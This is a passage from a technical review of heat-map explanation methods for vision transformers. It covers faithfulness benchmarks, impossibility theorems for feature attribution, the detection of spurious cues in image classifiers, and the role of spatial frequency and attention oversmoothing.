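| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed. The evidence for this is weak among the top-ranked methods, because the differences between Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout are within the confidence intervals. More convincing evidence is the gap between the best method and a random order, which is only 0.009 with black patches but 0.176 with blocked attention. Extreme black patches seem to disrupt the model so much that the order of removal hardly matters.

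They therefore recommend blocked attention. It is clearly the more sensitive test here, but sensitivity doesn't show that the resulting order is right. Sridhar and colleagues found that blocked attention can also bias a medical classifier.

Their second warning is that maps that depend on the class have an advantage over maps that don't. To remove it, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes. With blocked attention, Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and rollout (0.413). Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from information about the class. But the averaged version also uses absolute gradients, which may have separately harmed Grad-CAM.

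The study used 116 test scans and a model with an accuracy of 0.57. An explanation can be faithful to a weak model, but the ranking of methods may differ for a stronger model.

### What a complete attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, approach the problem mathematically. They consider someone who has an attribution for one input and wants to infer how the model's output would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem has four premises:

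- The attribution is complete: its values add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- It is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes under study.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks form such a class.

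Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, satisfy the first two premises. A model with one feature x shows the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly near 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
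| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

All three models get an attribution of 1, so we can't tell from the attribution which one we have. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may use only one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

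It follows that any rule for choosing between two local behaviours from the attribution alone satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours. A coin flip reaches 1. A positive value therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

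The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods could work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on three small image datasets, where integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. The last three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about whole patches, and none of the models was a ViT.

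Despite the theorem, a complete attribution such as integrated gradients still correctly accounts for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. It is a mistake to treat this as a prediction about small changes to the image. The theorem doesn't cover rollout, Grad-CAM and RISE because they are not complete, but that doesn't guarantee they are faithful.

Dropping the baseline while keeping completeness can lead to a contradiction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers a model that outputs the same nonzero number for every input. No feature affects the output, so each should get zero, but completeness requires the values to add up to that number. AttnLRP, which divides the class score itself, avoids the contradiction by assigning some of the relevance to bias terms.

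Other impossibility results concern correlated features, which are common in images because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models can rely on different ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that feature-by-feature attribution can fail even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For example, a single score for both of the cow's ears would at least avoid dividing the credit between them.

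Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they show that we can test sensitivity by changing the feature many times and running the model on each version. In their example, the features are ten pixels where a watermark might appear, and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, at least 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. This takes a lot of computation, but it tests sensitivity directly, and a test designed for a particular model could need far fewer runs.

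## Using heat maps to find wrong cues

People often use heat maps to check whether a model relies on something that merely accompanied a class in its training images. If the map for "malignant" falls on a ruler beside a mole, or the map for "arthritis" falls on a hospital's label, the model probably does. In the best-known example, LIME highlighted the snow behind animals that a classifier had labelled as wolves. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes radiologists who used saliency maps to judge whether a model of lung images focused on arrows, image borders or left-right markers.

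This argument can fail in two ways. A bright patch off the object may be an artefact, such as a high-norm token. Even when the bright patches are on the object, the model may be using a wrong cue, such as the texture of a cow's coat, which could lead it to classify a cow-print sofa as a cow.

### Planted cues

To measure both kinds of error, we need to know which cue a model uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the cues themselves. In one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one age group. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

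They then added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if its prediction changed to the marked class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if it changed for fewer than 10%.

The table compares the heat maps for bone age with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated maps score close to 0.

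| Cue and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, model relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, model ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, model relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps mark the tag when the model relies on it, but they also mark it fairly strongly when the model does not use it. On dog photographs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map for a model that did not use the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). All four methods largely missed the blur. The models tested were convolutional networks, so the errors may be larger or smaller in ViTs.

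*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspected. Comparing the maps of an affected and an unaffected model could help find such cues, but someone checking a single model usually has no unaffected version of it.

Grad-CAM can even highlight the place where a cue would be when the cue is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top-left corner of every automobile training image. Grad-CAM then still highlights that corner in test images without the square. The textbook considers this a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map can expose the shortcut even when the square isn't visible. But an empty corner can't be the evidence for that particular prediction, so the highlight is at most a warning about the model in general.

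Combining maps from many images makes a repeated cue easier to notice. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ranks image segments, such as eyes or a watermark, by their attribution and averages the ranks across images. In a test with a convolutional network, a planted watermark stood out once about 15% of the training images contained it. The network still used the eyes at that point and relied heavily on the watermark only when it was more common.

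### Scoring influence outside the object

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* replaces the visual check with a score. It drops each of the 196 tokens of ViT-B/16 in turn and records how much the probability of the true class falls. It then compares the tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside it:

- A-TSI = average influence outside / average influence inside
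- M-TSI = largest influence outside / largest influence inside

A Token Spuriosity Index (TSI) above 1 means that tokens outside the object matter more than tokens inside it. Suppose the average influence is 0.001 outside and 0.004 inside, but one token on a watermark has an influence of 0.03 and the strongest token on the object has 0.02. A-TSI, the ratio of the averages, is then 0.25, and M-TSI, the ratio of the maxima, is 1.5, so only M-TSI flags the image.

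The study used the ImageNet validation set and three versions of ViT-B/16, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. It left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 tokens. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model misclassified the other 12,458.

| Average score | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
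| M-TSI, all models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI, at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI, all models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI, at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO has the lowest scores throughout. The study also concludes that misclassified images generally score higher, but A-TSI is lower on these images for two of the three models. For those two models, M-TSI is also lower when the box covers more than 80 tokens, so the higher M-TSI averages come from small objects.

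M-TSI is biased when the object is small. If a box covers 20 of the 196 tokens and all the influences are random noise, the largest one falls outside the box about 90% of the time (176/196). The score also measures influence on the true class's probability, even if the model chose another class. A watermark that pulled the model towards the wrong class could lower that probability, which would give its token a negative influence, and M-TSI ignores negative influences.

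Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest M-TSI were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" for all three models. The researchers examined several hundred high-scoring images and found watermarks, but also tiny objects, athletes next to the ball, nearly identical classes, and boxes that covered only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. Many of these are annotation problems or reasonable uses of context, such as treating a keyboard as evidence for a space bar.

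Dropping one token at a time is also better at finding compact cues, such as a watermark that fills one or two patches. A pasture fills many patches, and when one is dropped the model can still use the others, as with the cow's ears. The score could therefore miss the classic case of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them.

To check its scores, the study masked the 20 most influential tokens in the label-trained model, which lowered the model's confidence by 0.20. Masking the tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered it by 0.11. This difference is unsurprising because the study's ranking itself comes from removing tokens. A more independent check added noise either to the object or to its surroundings in 4,375 images from 20 classes. The noise check and the token scores agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending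 on the model and score. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two unrelated tests that each flagged 20% of images would agree on 68%. The study acknowledges that it did not validate the scores against labelled spurious cues.

It also applied the method to mammograms, using the breast area instead of a bounding box. In some high-scoring examples, influential tokens were outside the breast, on chest fat tissue. These pictures were selected, so they show that the method can identify possible wrong cues, but not how often it is right about them.

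### Medical images: measurements and impressions

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) fine-tuned ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin models on 17,092 images of blood cells in eight classes and 780 breast ultrasound images in three classes. They used deletion and insertion tests on 520 blood-cell images and 117 ultrasound images to compare Grad-CAM with gradient rollout, which weights attention by class gradients.

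| Test | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells, deletion (lower is better), Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, deletion, gradient rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Blood cells, insertion (higher is better), Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Blood cells, insertion, gradient rollout | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, deletion, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
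| Ultrasound, deletion, gradient rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, insertion, Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Ultrasound, insertion, gradient rollout | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms gradient rollout, but rollout does better in their deletion results for ViT and Swin on both datasets. DINO with Grad-CAM has the best score in all four tests. This doesn't establish that DINO is easier to explain, because the score also depends on how quickly a model loses confidence in any damaged image. The models also differ in size, from Tiny to Base. Results like these can depend on how the pixels are removed, as Poolpol and colleagues found with breast MRI scans.

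The rest of the evidence is visual. Barekatain and Glocker describe Grad-CAM's maps as focused and gradient rollout's as scattered, and they single out DINO's maps for covering a whole cell or following the edge of a lesion. In one error, DINO called a monocyte an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence, and the map was bright around the nucleus. They suggest that the model misread the nucleus's shape and granularity. The map shows only that the region mattered, so it is compatible with a misreading of either feature.

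Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, ranked the methods differently on four other medical datasets. Attention maps generally beat Grad-CAM, and a method designed for transformers beat both. They judged the maps against marked regions of interest, which tests localization. In slides about the work, they warn that good or bad examples are easy to pick out and that judging maps by eye can mislead.

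### More faithful maps for chest X-rays

A more faithful map should make wrong cues easier to find. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) starts from TransMM, a method by Chefer and colleagues that multiplies attention weights by their class gradients. The thesis also splits each token into learned features with a sparse autoencoder. For every patch, it multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature and adds up the products. It then increases the weight of patches with unusually high totals in the attention map and reduces the weight of those with unusually low totals.

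Šula tested this on a ViT-B/16 that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy with 95.4% accuracy. A third version, used as a control, shuffled which feature was linked to which direction in the token.

| Method | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
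| With real features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| With shuffled features | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |

The improvements over TransMM are 10.5%, 43.0% and 10.8%. The thesis reports a 7.3% advantage over shuffled features on SaCo, but this is the absolute difference between the scores (0.073), and the relative improvement is about 17%.

Šula concludes from the control that the features' meanings are essential, but the formula suggests a simpler reading. Let f be the feature activations, D the matrix that turns them back into a token x, and g the gradient at that token. The patch's total is then

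Σₖ (Dᵀg)ₖ fₖ = g · (Df) ≈ g · x

This is nearly the token multiplied by its gradient (g · x), which can be computed without an autoencoder. The approximation should be good, because the autoencoders in the three layers used here reproduce 91% to 94% of the variance in the tokens. Shuffling D destroys the approximation, so the control shows that the total must reflect the real token. Using g · x directly would better test whether the features add anything.

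The thesis also examines individual features in ImageNet photographs. One responds to text and watermarks, and the method used it to darken those patches on the map. Šula suggests this probably keeps the model from exploiting the text, but the method changes only the map, not the model's prediction. If the model did rely on the watermark, darkening it would hide the cue a user needs to find. In other failures, the method darkened a giant panda's fur and a vulture's feathers. Šula did not test the maps with doctors and leaves that to future work.

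### Can people find the cue?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
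| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people more cautious, but the typical participant still didn't reject the model, even after a warning. The typical participant rejected it only when given both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user names, such as a striped pattern, so the user has to suspect the cue first. We can't tell from the participants' ratings how many of them identified the cue.

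*Two4Two* (2021) reports how often people found planted cues without heat maps. Its 30 participants looked at pictures of abstract animals arranged according to a model's output; 43% found a colour cue and 47% found a rotation cue. A heat map would have to beat these rates to be worth adding. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) repeated the task with 240 people, but it compared the arranged pictures with concepts and altered images, not with heat maps.

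Results on the wolves and huskies are more encouraging. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments in which 1,150 people studied explanations and then tried to predict a model's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, reports that every heat map method improved people's predictions for the biased model. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped most. Plain saliency was among the worst methods on this task but the best on a task with leaves, and no method helped significantly on a third task. None of the faithfulness metrics predicted which maps would help people.

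Heat maps seem to help doctors only a little. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that clinicians generally like them, but the more rigorous studies were less favourable. In one of those studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% got worse. The study measured diagnosis, so the maps could still help someone audit the model.

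### Confirming a suspected cue

If a heat map suggests that a model relies on a wrong cue, we can test this without relying on the map. Adebayo and colleagues give a good example. They pasted the hospital tag onto images from other classes and counted how many predictions changed to the suspected class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) instead changes features inside the network. In a model that classifies skin lesions, strengthening the internal features for a "band-aid" raised the score of a benign class more than any other, and weakening them lowered it. This kind of test also works for cues such as blur, but only if someone thinks to test for them.

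### Maps for vision-language models

For a vision-language model, a map has to explain the answer to a particular question. *AnswerMap* (2026) builds one without access to the model's weights. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains the object in question. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid.

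On Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting the eight brightest cells in the heat map changed 53.4% of correct answers to questions about text in images. Deleting cells chosen by occlusion changed 48.8%, compared with 18.8% for attention and 8.2% for random cells. On two larger models, the lead over occlusion shrank to less than one percentage point.

The multiplication can create false bright spots. If one truck is in row 2, column 3 and another is in row 6, column 7, the map also lights up the empty cells at row 2, column 7 and row 6, column 3.

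A deeper limitation is that AnswerMap shows where the model recognises the object in isolated strips, but the model may have used something else to answer the original question about the whole image. The deletion test is therefore important evidence that those strips are related to the original answer.

AnswerMap can also help find misleading cues. In a test where the model sometimes said that an absent object was present, the map's highest value distinguished true from false claims fairly well (0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Deleting the brightest region reversed 69.5% of the false claims, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Many of them therefore seem to depend on something specific that the model mistook for the object, although the paper describes them as having no anchor in the image.

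The paper also gave the model a close-up of the brightest region along with the full image. The model had answered 42 of 500 questions wrong, and this close-up corrected half of them, while a close-up of a random region corrected 38%. But the close-up of the brightest region also turned 4% of the right answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

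## What a map of places leaves out: spatial frequency

A heat map that is bright on a cow doesn't show whether the model recognised the animal's overall form or the hairs of its coat. Broad forms have lower spatial frequencies than hairs, and Fourier and wavelet transforms measure this difference.

### Waves and wavelets

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row of N pixels, x₀ to x_{N−1}, as a sum of waves that each cover the whole row:

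X_k = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

The Fourier coefficient X_k is a complex number (i is the square root of −1). Its length is the strength of the wave with k cycles per row, and its angle is the wave's phase, which determines where the peaks fall. X₀ is the sum of the pixels. Coefficients above N/2 mirror those below it, so the fastest wave alternates from one pixel to the next. For an image, we transform the rows and then the columns. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels can therefore contain up to 112 cycles in each direction. Many studies instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is similar but needs only real numbers.

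A wavelet is a short pattern that we can move and stretch. From one pattern ψ, we get a whole family:

ψ_{s,u}(x) = (1/√s) ψ((x − u)/s)

where u sets the position and s the size. A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly the image contains the pattern at that position and size. The simplest pattern, the Haar wavelet, compares neighbours. For each pair of pixels, we record half the sum (the average) and half the difference (the detail), then repeat this on the averages. Standard versions scale the numbers slightly differently.

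| Row of pixels | Fourier coefficients X₀ to X₃ | Haar average | Haar coarse detail | Haar fine details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 2, 6, 2 | 16, 0, 8, 0 | 4 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| 6, 6, 2, 2 | 16, 4−4i, 0, 4+4i | 4 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| 6, 2, 4, 4 | 16, 2+2i, 4, 2−2i | 4 | 0 | 2, 0 |

The first row has fine stripes, the second has one broad step, and both have the same average brightness. Both the Haar and Fourier transforms distinguish these two rows. The third row has a stripe only on the left. The Haar transform records this as a single fine detail in the left-hand position, but the Fourier transform spreads it over every frequency.

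Both transforms are reversible, so neither loses information, but the form of the input still affects a network's accuracy. Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026), in *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, trained convolutional networks and ViTs on the Fourier version of images. Accuracy fell sharply, which they attribute to the Fourier version's lack of local features. Fourier versions did better on datasets whose useful features extend over the whole image.

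### Frequency in the image, in the tokens and in the map

Papers on ViTs use the word "frequency" for different things, and mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions. The table gives the highest possible frequency of each kind for ViT-B/16.

| Frequency in | What varies | Highest frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input image | Brightness or colour, from pixel to pixel | 112 cycles per image |
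| The token grid | One entry of the token vectors, from patch to patch | 7 cycles per image |
| The heat map | Importance, from place to place | 7 for a patch map, 112 for a pixel map |

Suppose stripes with a period of 4 pixels cover an image 224 pixels wide. They have a high frequency, 224/4 = 56 cycles per image. But exactly four stripes fit into each 16-pixel patch, so the patches are identical and, apart from their position codes, so are their tokens. The frequency across the token grid is therefore zero. A heat map that gives every patch the same importance also has a frequency of zero.

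The faint grid in pixel gradients is a high frequency in the heat map, and it appears even when the photograph contains no such pattern. Shi and colleagues apply a Fourier transform along the entries of a single token, so their "frequency" has nothing to do with distance in the image.

### One score for 768 numbers

A patch-level heat map replaces the 768 numbers in each patch with a single score. Over the whole image, 150,528 numbers become 196 scores.

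With 14 scores across, the map can show at most 7 cycles per image, because a wave needs at least two samples per cycle. The stripes with 56 cycles are eight times too fine. Some studies acknowledge this limit. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its 14 by 14 maps show the important region of a hand but can't resolve the boundaries of the fingers. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees by their bark, uses 7 by 7 maps that show the right area of the trunk but not the individual fissures, which may well be the evidence a texture classifier uses.

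A finer grid would not fully solve the problem. A heat map shows how important each place is, and in a striped area those scores need not follow the stripes. The reader needs to know which of the patterns in that area the model used, and a single score per place can't show that at any resolution.

### Two models with the same map

Imagine a black image with one striped patch, in which pairs of columns alternate between a brightness of 1 and 0.2. The first model multiplies the average brightness of each patch by 10 and adds up the results. The striped patch has an average brightness of 0.6, so the score is 6.

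The second model detects stripes. In every patch, it averages the columns where bright stripes would be, subtracts the average of the columns where dark stripes would be, and multiplies the difference by 7.5. The striped patch gives 7.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 6, and the black patches give 0.

Removing the striped patch lowers both models' scores from 6 to 0, and removing any other patch changes nothing. The two models give the same score for every possible set of visible patches. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley values use only these scores, so each method produces the same map for both models, however many runs it uses.

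The models nevertheless behave very differently when we change what is inside the striped patch instead of removing it. If we replace the stripes with plain grey of brightness 0.6, the first model still scores 6 and the second scores 0. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier would still work with a blurry camera needs this information.

### Why pixel maps help only in part

Pixel-level maps have enough resolution to show stripes 4 pixels apart. The table gives the values they assign in the striped patch.

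| Pixel map | Brightness model, bright column | Brightness model, dark column | Stripe model, bright column | Stripe model, dark column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.059 | −0.059 |
| Input times gradient | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.059 | −0.012 |

The two models' maps differ in sign, because the brightness model counts every pixel in favour of the class and the stripe model counts dark columns against it. But if a display takes absolute values and rescales the maps, then for both models the gradient map is 1 everywhere and the input-times-gradient map is 1 on bright columns and 0.2 on dark ones. Input times gradient shows stripes even for the brightness model, which does not depend on them, because the method multiplies the gradient by a striped image.

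Real networks also add the grid noise described earlier. More fundamentally, a pixel doesn't belong to any one frequency. Brightening a single pixel by 1 changes every Fourier coefficient by a complex number of magnitude 1, so a pixel's score combines the model's responses to all frequencies.

Pixel maps can still give useful hints. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used layer-wise relevance propagation on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, to see which one a model followed. However, the reader has to recognise the pattern by eye, and the map doesn't measure how much shape or texture contributed.

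Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, go further and say that existing attribution methods cannot show whether a model relies more on texture or on shape. That claim is too strong for signed pixel maps, as the stripe model shows, but it is right for a map with one score per patch. Their wavelet map of a fox separates the fur in its ear, at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels, from the shape of the ear, at 2 to 4 pixels, while a pixel map shows both as a single bright ear.

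### Why explanations stayed spatial

Jia, Bao and Ma (2019) wrote in *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* that work on interpretation mainly analysed the spatial domain and had rarely studied frequency. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* that explanation techniques overlooked frequency components.

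Few authors say why they use spatial maps, and the reason they state most clearly is that heat maps are easy to read. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls heat maps the most prevalent presentation of their kind and says that locating the important regions directly helps people understand a model. *One Wave To Explain Them All* calls pixel maps "intuitive and convenient", and adds that researchers have often overlooked the choice of domain. A bright coefficient at 56 cycles per image means little to most people, who would easily recognize a highlighted cow's ear.

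Computation time is another stated reason, at least for finding the frequencies that a model relies on for a whole class. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) estimates that an earlier method, which tests one frequency at a time, would need 354 days of computation on ImageNet.

Other causes are likely, but we are inferring them because these authors don't give them. A ViT processes an image as patches, with a token for each. We can drop a token and leave the rest of the computation intact, but no token represents a spatial frequency such as 56 cycles per image, so removing a frequency means altering the pixels of every patch.

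The usual tests also reward localization. Researchers can score it against object outlines, but they have no comparable set of images in which people have marked the frequencies a model should use.

ViTs inherited many of their explanation methods from convolutional networks. Grad-CAM, for example, adds up feature maps that may respond to stripes, edges or colours. The sum keeps the locations of the responses but not which features produced them, and this information is also lost when the formula is applied to a grid of tokens.

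A few explanation methods do examine spatial frequency. Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed removing one frequency at a time and recording the change in the class score. CartoonX (2022) found small sets of wavelets that were enough to preserve a prediction, and ShearletX (2023) did the same with shearlets, which are related directional patterns. Kasmi and colleagues followed with their wavelet method. *One Wave To Explain Them All*, which later presented the method WAM, still counts "hardly a handful" of earlier works. For ViTs specifically, *Wavelet-Based Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Transformers via Frequency-Aware Ablations* (Abraham, Hauenstein and Scheirer, 2025) reports findings that it calls preliminary.

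Researchers have studied spatial frequency extensively to compare whole models and their resistance to noise, but they have rarely used it to explain a single prediction.

### Which frequencies Vision Transformers use

Frequency matters for explanations only if ViTs depend on some frequencies more than others, and not only on broad shapes. Early work studied convolutional networks. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) showed that these networks use fine detail that people can hardly see.

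Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, added random noise from a narrow band of frequencies to photographs and compared its effect on a ViT and a ResNet. Low-frequency noise did more damage to the ViT, and high-frequency noise did more damage to the ResNet. Experiments that removed frequencies gave similar results. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies lowers the accuracy of convolutional networks more than that of ViTs. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found ViT-B more accurate than ResNet when only low frequencies remained. When only high frequencies remained, Swin and two other modified transformers were more accurate than ViT-B.

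Park and Kim conclude that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture. This does not strictly follow from their frequency results, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies as well as low ones. In the fox example, the shape of the ear appeared at a scale of 2 to 4 pixels, among the finest in the image.

ViTs also use fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, on 1,200 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. When the model chose one of the two objects, it followed the shape 60% of the time, compared with 96% for people. It followed the shape steadily more often as the images became blurrier, so the unblurred texture had been deciding many of its answers. A map of places could not have revealed this, because the shape and the texture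 cover the same area.

Blurring also made the model's mistakes more like people's. Wolff and colleagues measured this with a coefficient that is 0 when two sets of mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they match completely. The coefficient rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with a blur of 2.5 pixels, then fell with stronger blur. They suggest that the best blur roughly matches the filtering in the human visual system when people see an image for only a fifth of a second.

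*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports that networks are sensitive to a band of frequencies 2 to 4 times as wide as the one people use to recognise objects. Properties of this band account for 51% of the differences in shape preference between networks. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the blurring experiment, but it covers more models.

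### Attention evens out the tokens

Because attention averages over tokens, it tends to reduce the differences between them. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a single entry, and the attention matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If the tokens start at 10 and 0, one attention step gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

and a second step gives 5.2 and 4.8. The average stays at 5, but the difference shrinks to 0.2 of its previous size each time, from 10 to 2 to 0.4. On a grid of two tokens, the average is the zero frequency and the difference is the only other one. Attention therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and weakens fast variation.

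Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that repeatedly applying any softmax attention matrix makes all the tokens approach the same value, whatever the queries and keys are. This happens because all the weights are positive and each row adds up to 1. The result also holds when each layer has a different matrix.

In the theorem, "high frequency" means everything except the average, so the result doesn't imply that fine detail disappears first. For example, each token in a row of four might give 0.49 of its attention to itself, 0.49 to the token two places away and 0.01 to each of the others. After one step, the fastest pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), keeps 96% of its strength, while the slower pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) vanishes.

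Skip connections add the output of the attention step to the original tokens, so 10 and 0 become 16 and 4. The difference grows from 10 to 12, but the average doubles from 5 to 10, so the difference is smaller in proportion. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call this dilution and consider it inevitable as ViTs get deeper. They argue that MLPs can't prevent it either, because they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor.

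That argument rests on upper bounds, and a small counterexample shows that an MLP can restore the difference between tokens. If the MLP adds 4 × (token − 5) to each of the tokens 6 and 4 from the first step, they return to 10 and 0, and their average is still 5. This works only because the constant 5 in the MLP matches the average, but a trained network can learn such constants.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, also reject the claim that smoothing is inevitable. Attention also multiplies the tokens by value and output matrices, which can scale them by negative numbers. Suppose these matrices multiply everything by −0.5. The attention output for 10 and 0 is then −3 and −2 instead of 6 and 4, and the skip connection gives 7 and −2. The average falls from 5 to 2.5 while the difference falls only from 10 to 9, so the tokens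 differ more relative to their average. In general, a pattern that the attention weights scale by a and the matrices scale by h changes by a factor of 1 + ah per layer. Here the factors are 0.5 for the average and 0.9 for the difference.

This analysis leaves out MLPs and normalization and keeps attention fixed, so measurements of actual ViTs matter more. Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens do become more alike with depth in ViTs trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small ViT trained on CIFAR, a dataset of tiny photographs. Park and Kim measured the effects of attention and MLPs separately in a ViT on ImageNet. In nearly every layer, attention lowered the high frequencies across the token grid and the MLPs raised them again, though in the earliest layers attention raised them too.

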